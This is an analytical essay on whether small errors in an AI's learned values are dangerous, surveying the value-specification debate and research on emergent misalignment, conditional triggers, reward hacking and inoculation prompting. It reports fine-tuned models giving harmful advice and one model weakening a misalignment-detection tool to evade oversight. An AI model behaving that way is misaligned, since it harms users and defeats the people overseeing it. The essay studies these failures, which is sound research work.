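The website's portraits came from StyleGAN, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. A *generator* turns random numbers into pictures, and a *discriminator* scores how much each picture looks like a real photograph. Visitors to the website see ordinary samples from the generator. A system that pursued a learned goal as hard as it could would be more like a search through every possible image for the one the discriminator scores highest.

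Searches like this have often produced poor results. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of a network as strongly as possible, with no other constraint, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns.

In the discussion of Grace's essay, one commenter argued that the most face-like face should mean the face to which the generator assigns the highest probability, and posted a test. StyleGAN2, a later version of the system, starts from random numbers that follow bell curves, so its most probable starting point has every number at zero. According to the commenter, the face it makes from that point is perfectly normal.

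The test shows that maximizing a model's own score can be harmless. But that score was the probability of the starting numbers, and the generator had learned to turn such numbers into faces, so the search was unlikely to find anything else. Soares was probably thinking of the score from the discriminator or some other face detector. Another commenter predicted that the image with the highest discriminator score would look very strange, but hadn't tried it.

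The most probable output is also often not what people want. A third commenter pointed out that a language model's most probable essay is a single word, or the same word repeated if the essay has to be long. People who ask for a good essay or a good future want the model to judge quality correctly even when it searches hard for quality.

Grace's defenders replied that nobody uses image generators to find the image with the highest score, and that future AI systems needn't work that way either. An AI that did what a sensible person would typically do in each situation would be more like the generator. An option in between is for an AI to draw *n* plans from a model that imitates sensible people, and carry out the one that a learned scorer rates highest. A plan that the model proposes with probability *p* will be among the *n* draws with probability at most *np*, so choosing the best of *n*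 can't make any plan more than *n* times as likely. If one plan in 100 million is a disaster that the scorer rates highly, an AI that picks the best of 100 plans will choose such a disaster at most one time in a million. The drawback is the same as with a quantilizer, which rarely finds anything that people wouldn't have thought of.

Carlsmith takes a similar view of AI systems in general. He thinks people don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals they would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. He accepts that strange drives learned in training might lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. But he is less worried about this than Yudkowsky and Soares are, especially for AIs of intermediate ability.

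However, a developer can end up with hard optimization without intending to. In some kinds of training, one network chooses actions while another scores them, and the first gradually learns to choose actions that score well. As one commenter noted, if people stop correcting the scorer, the other network can learn actions that exploit the scorer's mistakes. Developers have some reason to continue such training if they want an AI to find better plans than people can. So the comparison with faces is good evidence that learned values won't usually lack an obvious part, but weak evidence about what happens under hard optimization.

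### Whether learned concepts match human ones

In 2019, Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued with John Wentworth about this in the comments on Grace's earlier essay. Wentworth had said nobody knows the right measure of distance between value systems. Shah answered that machine learning seems very good at learning measures of distance. Simple mathematical rules for recognizing objects or speech would be fragile too, but learned systems do these jobs without trouble.

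Wentworth disagreed completely. A network can be excellent at predicting the hidden part of a picture even if its measure of similarity differs from people's. Researchers already knew of cases where networks and people classified pictures differently, because tiny changes to a picture could cause a network to misidentify it.

Shah blamed the data and predicted that a system with far more pictures, perhaps touch and sound, and the chance to act on the world and see what happened would have roughly the human concept of a tree, though presumably not of a Christmas tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but didn't expect the same to be true of values. He thought the ideas of wanting something and being an agent were much more nebulous than the idea of a tree, and that nobody knew how to state them precisely.

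Shah and Wentworth turned out to be answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would happen, while Wentworth wanted a way to check. Wentworth compared himself to an engineer responsible for the safety of the largest bridge ever built. If an assistant said that millions of earlier bridges had stood, so this one probably would too, the engineer would still insist on simulating it, because a pattern in smaller bridges may not hold for the largest one. Another participant objected that if the world is saved, it doesn't matter whether anyone verified beforehand that it would be.

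Wentworth's bridge analogy is a good argument against relying on a system that nobody can check. Shah was right to distinguish this from evidence that the system's concepts are wrong, since a bridge that nobody has checked might well stand.

They were closer on the practical question. Shah agreed that if somebody froze an AI's learned idea of human values and then greatly increased its abilities, the result would be reasonably likely to be bad, but he expected AIs to keep learning. He also wanted an AI that tries to help, as a personal assistant can without knowing everything the employer cares about, rather than one that guesses people's values and then optimizes for them. Niel's assistant would have done better by trying a little more to help, and didn't need a theory of what makes Niel's life go well. Wentworth replied that trying to help someone still involves ideas like what that person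 wants, so the hard part remains.

### What language models showed

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, was evidence against some of what MIRI had expected. In his view, GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, at least in writing, and it usually did what its users meant rather than what they literally said.

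The dispute goes back to a parable in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) about the Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a Pump. It doesn't understand English, but it has scanners and can match a photograph, so you tell it to get the person in the photograph as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. You also care about her health, her state of mind and perhaps the family dog, and each condition you add still leaves something out. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

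Some people have cited GPT-4 as proof that this was wrong, since it understands that you want your mother alive, but Barnett made a narrower claim. He accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values. He distinguished this from what MIRI had called the *value identification* problem, which is to find a function that people can consult and that reliably gives the value of any outcome. Understanding values isn't enough to solve that problem, because an AI that understands them might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answered when people asked, and Barnett thought its successors would soon provide an adequate function, meaning one about as good as human judgement. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

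Older texts support him on one point, that MIRI considered this part of the problem hard. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

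Texts from the same years support Yudkowsky and Soares. In the abstract of his paper, Soares warned that even a machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended." MIRI's technical agenda gave the example that people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this hasn't made them disapprove of contraceptives. The agenda also noted that nobody can write a rule that recognizes cats, though a system can learn to recognize them from examples, and it suggested that AIs could learn values in a similar way. So well before GPT-4, MIRI distinguished knowing what people intend from caring about it, and did not believe that programmers would have to write everything down.

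Together, these texts show that MIRI thought both problems were hard, which was also Barnett's conclusion. MIRI worried about more than making an AI care, as the example of Mickey's broom shows. The contraceptives example shows that it also did not expect AIs to fail to understand people.

The point at which AI comes to understand human values may matter more than who said what. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." If that had been true, an AI would have understood human values only when it was almost powerful enough to take over, too late for its developers to use that understanding. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language ability so early. One of Yudkowsky's readers described the old paradox as being that an AI has to understand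 before it can care, but by the time it understands, it is dangerous if it doesn't care. Understanding came before that level of power, so developers can now use it to train systems that are still weak enough to correct. This seems to be the most important thing Barnett's evidence shows, and it doesn't depend on how one reads the parable.

### Knowing and caring

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the parable saying it was about the complexity of human values, not about what an AI could understand. In a longer comment, he explained that to get what you want from a very powerful system, its preferences must contain a certain amount of information. He used 13,333 bits as an example but said the true number might be anywhere from a hundred to a billion, which he considered roughly the same problem. He added that the parable wasn't about whether supplying this information is difficult, and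 would still hold if people could simply type in 13,333 answers to yes-or-no questions.

A system that learns what people value has to adopt those values as its own aims, but it may hold them only as beliefs about people. A con artist may understand what would make a widow happy better than a good friend does, and use that understanding to take her savings. When a language model correctly predicts that you want your mother out of the building alive, it shows that the information is among its beliefs. Yudkowsky says that in 2007 he would have told anyone who asked that a superintelligent AI could obviously make such predictions.

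Barnett answered that language models do what people want as well as predict it, since they carry out instructions, generally as the user intended. He asked Yudkowsky how capable an AI would have to become before it failed in the way the parable describes. He also asked whether it would count against Yudkowsky's theory if a model could do a wide range of remote jobs, followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down.

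The challenge is fair, because present evidence can't refute a theory that applies only to AIs far beyond any that exist. But a system that follows instructions for some other reason, such as that training rewarded it, would also obey in ordinary situations. Similarly, all four accounts of Ann and her biscuits fit everything she did. Good behaviour rules out many bad systems, including any that would blow up the building on a simple request, and it should make people somewhat more optimistic, but it can't distinguish between systems that behave well for different reasons.

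Barnett also argued that a good judge of outcomes would make it easier to get an AI to care about the right thing, because developers would only need it to care about the output of one function, not about something as complicated as human value. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's aims. The function has to exist physically, for example as a person who presses a button when the AI does well. A capable AI might discover that it can get more presses by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful, because judging work is usually easier than producing it, and supervisors could use other AI tools to help.

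Soares had a different objection. He argued that answering moral questions as well as a person isn't enough. People can say that you should call an ambulance if your friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but that doesn't mean they can name a goal that would still be good if a superintelligence optimized for it. An AI that aimed for whatever people approve of could create things that look good to them but aren't. Soares therefore thought people would have to specify values indirectly, by pointing the AI at what careful people would conclude after thinking for long enough. Using a language model's prediction of those conclusions instead could turn out much worse, because small errors in how it models human reasoning might grow at every step. He estimated that choosing what to aim for was less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the rest was getting an AI to aim for anything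 in particular.

If that is right, the complexity of values matters less than one might expect. If an AI's aims were a random string of bits, the chance of getting exactly the right 40 bits would be about one in a trillion. The chance of getting 13,333 right would be far smaller, but both are too small to rely on. One participant in the 2024 discussion used this to argue that an AI with randomly chosen aims would miss human values even if they were very simple. The same reasoning also supports the optimists, because if developers could reliably put 40 chosen bits into an AI's aims, they might well be able to put in 13,333. Yudkowsky and Barnett agree that some information has to get into the part of the system that determines what it does, but they disagree about whether current training puts it there.

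### What is left to specify after pretraining

A *pretrained model* is a neural network that has learned to predict large amounts of text but has not yet been trained to behave like an assistant. It already contains a lot of information about people. Conditional description length measures how much its developers still have to add.

The *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with people. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this into something measurable. They define a task as a collection of inputs together with a rule that scores each answer. The complexity of the task *T* at performance *δ*, given a model with weights *θ*, is

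*C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ*

The hypothesis is that this length is short for many tasks, even though any program that did equally well without the model would be very long.

Nobody can calculate the shortest length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs and measured their lengths. Some of their programs gave the model a prompt with a few worked examples. Others contained examples to train the model on, or a small set of extra weights to attach to it. The model also helped to compress the text. If it gives the next piece a probability of *p*, a program can store that piece in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a probability of 50% takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1% takes nearly seven.

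On grade-school mathematics problems, pretrained models got between 2.6% and 29.6% right without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about as much data as four text messages) brought Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. A program of around 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did hardly any better. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale that compares its translations with human ones.

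Some tasks needed longer programs. The best results at following precise instructions took slightly over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, and one small pretrained model needed about six gigabytes to do its best at mathematics. The training that follows pretraining greatly reduced these lengths, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits then made little further difference. However, that training had included examples of the same mathematics and instruction tasks, which may explain part of the effect.

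Researchers have also counted how many weights they need to change to adapt a model. LoRA, a common method, adds fewer than 1% as many weights as the model already has. Such counts can make the change look smaller or larger than it is. Another group compressed the changes made by later training to about one bit per weight, and took this as a sign of how little the model had learned. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that for a model with three billion weights, this is still three billion bits, a hundred times the size of the largest dataset they used to train it. A program that contained the dataset and repeated the training could reproduce the changes with far fewer bits.

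These lengths are in the same range as Yudkowsky's 13,333 bits, though his number was only an illustration and none of the tasks involved values. Documents that set out how a model should behave are a more direct comparison. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Both are in ordinary English, explain many of their reasons, and leave much to the model's judgement. A document of 20,000 words would contain about 120,000 bits by Shannon's estimate, or 15 kilobytes.

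A document can be this short because the model reading it has already learned the concepts it uses. The rule "Don't deceive people" can be three words long for a model that has learned what deception is from millions of examples, whereas the Outcome Pump would need deception defined in terms of the positions of objects. This learning also makes omissions less dangerous. Niel never said that his bike should have brakes, but a model that has read a lot about bikes would assume that it should.

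Developers who use a written constitution to guide training end up with two specifications, the document and the weights that training produces. Nobody wrote the weights, and nobody can read them like a document. If the weights don't match the document, the model will behave according to the weights.

### Why few bits need not mean robust values

Even if a program of a few kilobytes could give a model good values, somebody would still have to find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the finished program and did not count the process that produced it, which could draw on a whole dataset. Similarly, a four-digit door code contains only about 13 bits, but someone who doesn't know it may need thousands of attempts to guess it.

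Their definition also requires a rule that scores every answer. For mathematics problems, anyone can check whether the answer is 5. People have no such rule for the question of how an AI should use a galaxy. Developers can use human ratings instead, but then the short program selects behaviour that people rate highly, and Soares's objection applies.

The score is also an average over familiar inputs, so it has the same weakness as a learned reward's low average error. An accuracy of 72% on ordinary problems doesn't measure what happens if a powerful system searches for situations in which the program fails.

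Short programs can also select bad behaviour. A model trained on millions of novels, court records and arguments has learned to predict how swindlers talk as well as how honest people do. Suppose, as a simplification, that it can play a million different characters. Twenty bits are then enough to pick out any one of them, whether the kindest or the cruellest. An error in one bit matters less if similar characters have similar codes. In experiments on emergent misalignment, training a model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to behave badly more broadly, which suggests that a small change can be enough to turn a helpful character into a harmful one.

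## How small changes in training alter the values a model shows

Researchers can change one thing in a language model's training and see how differently the model behaves, but they can't rerun human evolution with one instinct altered. Since early 2025, they have run many of these training experiments, which test whether a small mistake in training produces a slightly worse model or a very different one. The experiments test less directly how bad the future would be if a slightly worse model controlled it.

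### A reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an early case. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to continue text in a positive tone, using a reward model based on people's ratings and a KL penalty to keep the output close to natural language. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded most for text people would rate lowest.

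A bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the KL penalty was reversed too, so the model still wrote natural language. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line.

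The bug was a small change to a program, but by the STARC measure it was about as large as an error can be, because a reversed reward ranks behaviours in the opposite order. It also resembles the near misses that worry Tomasik, since the output was so bad only because the rest of the system worked. But the bug was easy to detect by reading a few samples and to undo by fixing the code and training again.

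### Insecure code

Ziegler's model did what its faulty objective rewarded. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of new examples. Each of the 6,000 examples contained a request for help with Python code and an answer with a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about the flaw.

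Afterwards, the model also gave alarming answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a quick way to make money.

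Betley's team had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100, once for how well it fitted human values and once for coherence. The team counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for values and above 50 for coherence. About 20% of answers to eight questions were misaligned, but the team had chosen those questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). That rate is a better guide to how often the model gave misaligned answers.

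Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment.

The second control is the most informative part of the study because it changes only the users' messages and keeps every answer the same. Writing insecure code therefore can't be what made the model misbehave. Betley and colleagues suggested that a malicious motive is needed to explain secretly giving people flawed code, but not to explain giving them insecure code they asked for. People similarly expect a locksmith who secretly fits faulty locks to be dishonest in other ways, but don't expect that of one who teaches a class how to pick locks.

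Later work found some misalignment in this control. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it on GPT-4.1, a newer model, and again found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they added a note that the request was for a class and for legitimate purposes, as in the training examples, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same note, and in GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

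### How reliable the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried it on 12 open models, training each one twice with only the random starting conditions changed. Only two became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in only one run. When the original experiment did work, it could change a model's answers drastically. In one test, models had to complete a sentence about what they would do to somebody who had betrayed them. A model trained on secure code would "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

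On average, models had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before their other behaviour got measurably worse. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided the broad misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore describe the misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. This is reassuring for a developer who knows what to test for, since stopping in time requires a test that detects the problem.

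Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused more misalignment than training it on insecure code. A model trained on bad advice about cars, for example, included robbing a bank among its suggestions for making money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

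The format of the training data matters as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code to be completed, and made similar changes to other training sets. These changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Insecure code may therefore have little effect on many models partly because it looks so unlike the conversational questions in the tests.

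Domingues and colleagues ran the largest comparison of training sets, with 13 sets, eight open models and 3,202 test questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models trained on control sets with the same prompts but good answers showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers seem to cause the effect. But two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. Wang's team had already noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per set, which is a weakness because Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that a second run can turn out differently.

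### Changing very few numbers

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce the effect. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, in its smallest possible form. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the altered table is

*W′ = W + s b aᵀ*

where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and *s* is a fixed multiplier. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, *a* and *b* contain 10,000 numbers between them, compared with 25 million in the table. At 16 bits each, that is 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. By Shannon's estimate, a 20,000-word constitution contains about 15 kilobytes of information, though it takes up about 120 kilobytes as plain text.

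*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a single add-on of this kind can make a model with 14 billion weights misbehave broadly. If the add-on has 10,000 numbers, that is less than one for every million weights. The add-on is small by description length, but it may still make a large change to the weights, because it shifts nearly every entry in the table at once and Rao and colleagues set the multiplier to 256.

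Soligo and colleagues then found that training on different kinds of bad advice moved a model's internal activity in similar directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that they could use the direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. This suggested that a network might have something like a general direction for badness.

Li and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for all training data. They measured the similarity between directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. When they tried to repair the model trained on bad medical advice by removing the insecure-code direction, it misbehaved more.

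### The villain in the training data

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme. They found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

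One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, including villains. When developers train it to give bad advice, becoming more like a villain is an easy way to make that advice more likely, and the model picks up the villain's other habits too. OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning support this explanation. In these experiments, the model received only a score for each of its own answers, with higher scores for wrong ones, and never saw a bad answer written by somebody else. A score carries much less information than a written answer, yet the broad misalignment still appeared. The misalignment must therefore be easy to specify, presumably because the model has already learned most of it.

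Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Increasing one feature could make as many as 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI also reports features that seem to protect against misalignment, many of them related to answering questions or giving advice.

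Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the training data inside the model before fine-tuning. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. When they instead prompted a model to be evil, its evilness didn't depend on this distance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

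These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The villain features could be real but become more active on questions that resemble the training data. That would rule out a complete change of character, but not a partial one that depends on the subject.

### Reversal and what it leaves behind

OpenAI's misaligned model was easy to repair. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the misalignment on their main test by training the model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, or about 140 examples (the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another). Training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked almost as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

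Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery in a model trained on risky financial advice, after only 40 examples of safe advice. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the answers similar in length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misbehave again. They tested only one model, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but somebody should repeat OpenAI's experiment with answers of similar length.

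More worryingly, Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing harmless examples into the training data, or training on them afterwards, made models look well behaved on the usual questions. The models still misbehaved when a question contained a cue from the bad examples, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, with the earlier results for comparison. The cue in the last row is the note about legitimate purposes.

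| Model and training | Usual questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had asked for | Near 0 | 7.1% |

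Cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% reduced the misalignment on questions with a cue by only about a tenth. Training on harmless chats afterwards reduced it far more but did not eliminate it.

The cue can be innocuous. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

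### Permission to cheat

In late 2025, Anthropic studied *reward hacking*, a more realistic source of bad training data, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how developers score its work. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat this way on programming tasks also misbehaved more generally. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that one model produced a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on longer tasks with tools, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

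Anthropic's researchers then reworded the training prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was allowed, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still earned rewards for cheating, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since started using the method to train its Claude models.

As in Betley's control, what the model learned depended on whether someone had asked for the behaviour. The new instruction changes very little of the training text, but it greatly changes the meaning because it turns cheating into following instructions. A child who bluffs in a card game that allows it probably doesn't learn to be dishonest, but one who gets away with cheating at school might.

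Dubiński and colleagues found that a reworded prompt can also hide a problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when playing a role. When tested without that instruction, the model almost never called itself Hitler, whereas models trained without it did so 31% of the time. When tested with the instruction, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time, and it also did so at a substantial rate when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

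They suggest that Anthropic got better results partly because its models learned from their own answers, which included their reasoning. In Dubiński's tests with deliberately wrong trivia answers, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. In a different model, training on answers that included reasoning reduced it from 18.4% to 3.1%. In a separate study of the method, Anthropic also notes that it may be hard to tell in advance which wording will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

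### Drift, damage and single weights

Not every change in training has such broad effects, and some of what models learn is hard to remove. Ji and colleagues, in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), argued that language models are elastic. If developers train a model to behave well and then train it further, it tends to drift back towards how it behaved after pretraining. Larger datasets have more influence on the model, and pretraining uses far more data than any later stage. The drift was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. But the theory assumes the data is distributed in a particular way, and Ji and colleagues hadn't tested the theory across all of training.

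This kind of robustness is awkward because it protects the pretrained behaviour rather than the good behaviour that developers add later. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that emergent misalignment is mostly the erosion of that added behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that behaved better at the start tended to worsen more. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because further training on secure code does much less damage than training on insecure code.

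A little training can spread good behaviour as well as bad, and the good behaviour can last. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes mixing a small amount of data about beneficial traits into reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it improved on dozens of tests in areas the data didn't cover. It was also harder to push towards harmful behaviour afterwards.

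Models are much less sensitive to untargeted damage. Developers routinely round a model's weights to a few bits each to save memory, usually with little loss of ability. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports that researchers could remove 30% to 50% of a model with little loss of performance. But they then retrained it for the simpler job of turning text into numbers that a computer can compare, so the result isn't evidence that a model's values would survive the removal.

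Geometry explains much of the difference. In Fisher's model, a random step in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to any particular line. With 14 billion dimensions, one for each weight, a random step typically moves about 1/118,000 of its length in any given direction, so random noise would have to be roughly 118,000 times as large as a targeted change to move the model equally far towards misbehaviour. Rounding errors aren't perfectly random, but they are much closer to random noise than to fine-tuning, which moves the weights in whatever direction makes the training examples more likely. Like the sloppy models of cells, a language model can be robust to nearly all small changes and very sensitive to a few.

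Yu and colleagues found that setting one particular weight to zero could disable some models, and they called such weights "super weights". *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that these weights are critical in two sizes of a model called OLMo, but doesn't show that every modern model has them. Removing the weights with the largest values had no effect in the two models tested, so size alone doesn't reveal which weights matter. A model that loses a super weight can no longer write sensibly and does little further harm, whereas a model trained on bad advice is as fluent as before.

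### Whether these changes are small

The changes in these experiments are small by some measures and large by others. Betley's six thousand examples are a minute fraction of what a model reads in pretraining, but every one shows an assistant secretly harming somebody who trusted it. Most people would say that an employee who did that 6,000 times in a row had seriously wrong values.

A training set with a few bad examples is closer to a mistake that a careful developer might make. The evidence on such training sets is mixed. Wang and colleagues needed about 25% bad answers in health advice, or 75% in code, before their usual test showed even mild misalignment. But the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, and Dubiński and colleagues could bring out misaligned answers at 5% with the right cue.

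These experiments also test only the first of two steps. In the first step, the training developers choose gives a model certain values. In the second, those values might shape the future. Emergent misalignment shows that the first step can magnify an error. Yudkowsky's thesis is about the second step when the values are nearly human. A model that recommends bank robbery doesn't test this thesis, because its values, if it has any, are not nearly human.

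The results create a problem for Grace's more hopeful argument. She expected the errors in learned values to be about as large as the differences between people, if the data was good and the system wasn't pretending. But a narrow flaw in the data can apparently cause a much larger error.

But the same results weaken the assumption that each part of a complex set of values goes right or wrong independently, which makes such values look hopeless to copy. In language models, good traits seem to come partly in bundles, and so do bad ones. A designer with a 99% chance of getting each of a thousand parts right would almost never get them all right if the parts were independent, but would succeed 99% of the time if they all went right or wrong together. Language models fall somewhere in between, since Domingues and colleagues found that they can go wrong in quite different ways. Bundling makes it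 less likely that a model will lack only one human value, such as boredom, but more likely that a single mistake will affect many values.

### Whether the behaviour shows values

These experiments mostly measure what models write in reply to short questions, which may not show what the models care about.

Several findings suggest that the misaligned answers are partly an act. Many of the features Wang and colleagues found are about sarcasm and satire, and increasing the toxic persona feature made the model answer like a comically evil character. Rao and colleagues ran a standard test of harmful requests on their misaligned model and found no strong sign that it had become more willing to help with them. Its bad answers came mainly in reply to harmless questions.

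The grading is also imprecise. When Li and colleagues had people score 200 answers for evilness, those scores correlated with the grading model's scores at only about 0.6. That is good enough to detect a large difference between two groups of answers, but not to identify the kind of motive behind a single answer.

Behaviour that changes with the subject is particularly hard to interpret. The model trained on poisoned recipes might have one set of values with a strange exception for fish, two sets of values, or no stable values at all. Its answers about road trips and fishing trips are consistent with all three. If a person were kind everywhere except near the sea, we would suspect a problem other than a slightly mistaken idea of kindness.

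The weakened detection tool is better evidence of a goal than a rude answer. Weakening it fits a plan in which the model protects its own misbehaviour, and the model did so during a realistic task where nobody had asked for anything harmful. But a model that had learned to imitate treacherous AI systems in fiction might do the same. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test whether the model pursued the same aim by different means in unfamiliar situations, including ones where a fictional villain would give up.

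The distinction may matter little to someone using the model, since sabotaged code is just as harmful if it comes from imitation, but it matters more for predicting what a more capable successor would do. Most of these experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, or fairly small open ones, although Li and colleagues included the newer Qwen3.5-27B. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to the effect, so the results may understate how sensitive the largest current models are.

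## Whether a small error in values can be corrected or contained

A fault in a model's values does limited harm if its developers notice it and retrain the model. OpenAI removed nearly all the misbehaviour from its misaligned GPT-4o by retraining it on only about 140 examples. Yudkowsky's argument is about a future that slightly wrong goals already control, when it is too late to correct them. Whether a small error leads to such a future depends on what people and AI systems do before then.

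### Correction against influence

Katja Grace pointed out in 2019 that the usual examples of fragile value assume an AI that takes over the world suddenly and keeps its values forever. She granted that imperfect alignment would be a big problem in that case. But AI might become a large part of the world gradually, while people go on modifying it, changing what they use it for and building replacements. The outcome would then depend on how fast people correct the errors compared with how fast AI's influence grows.

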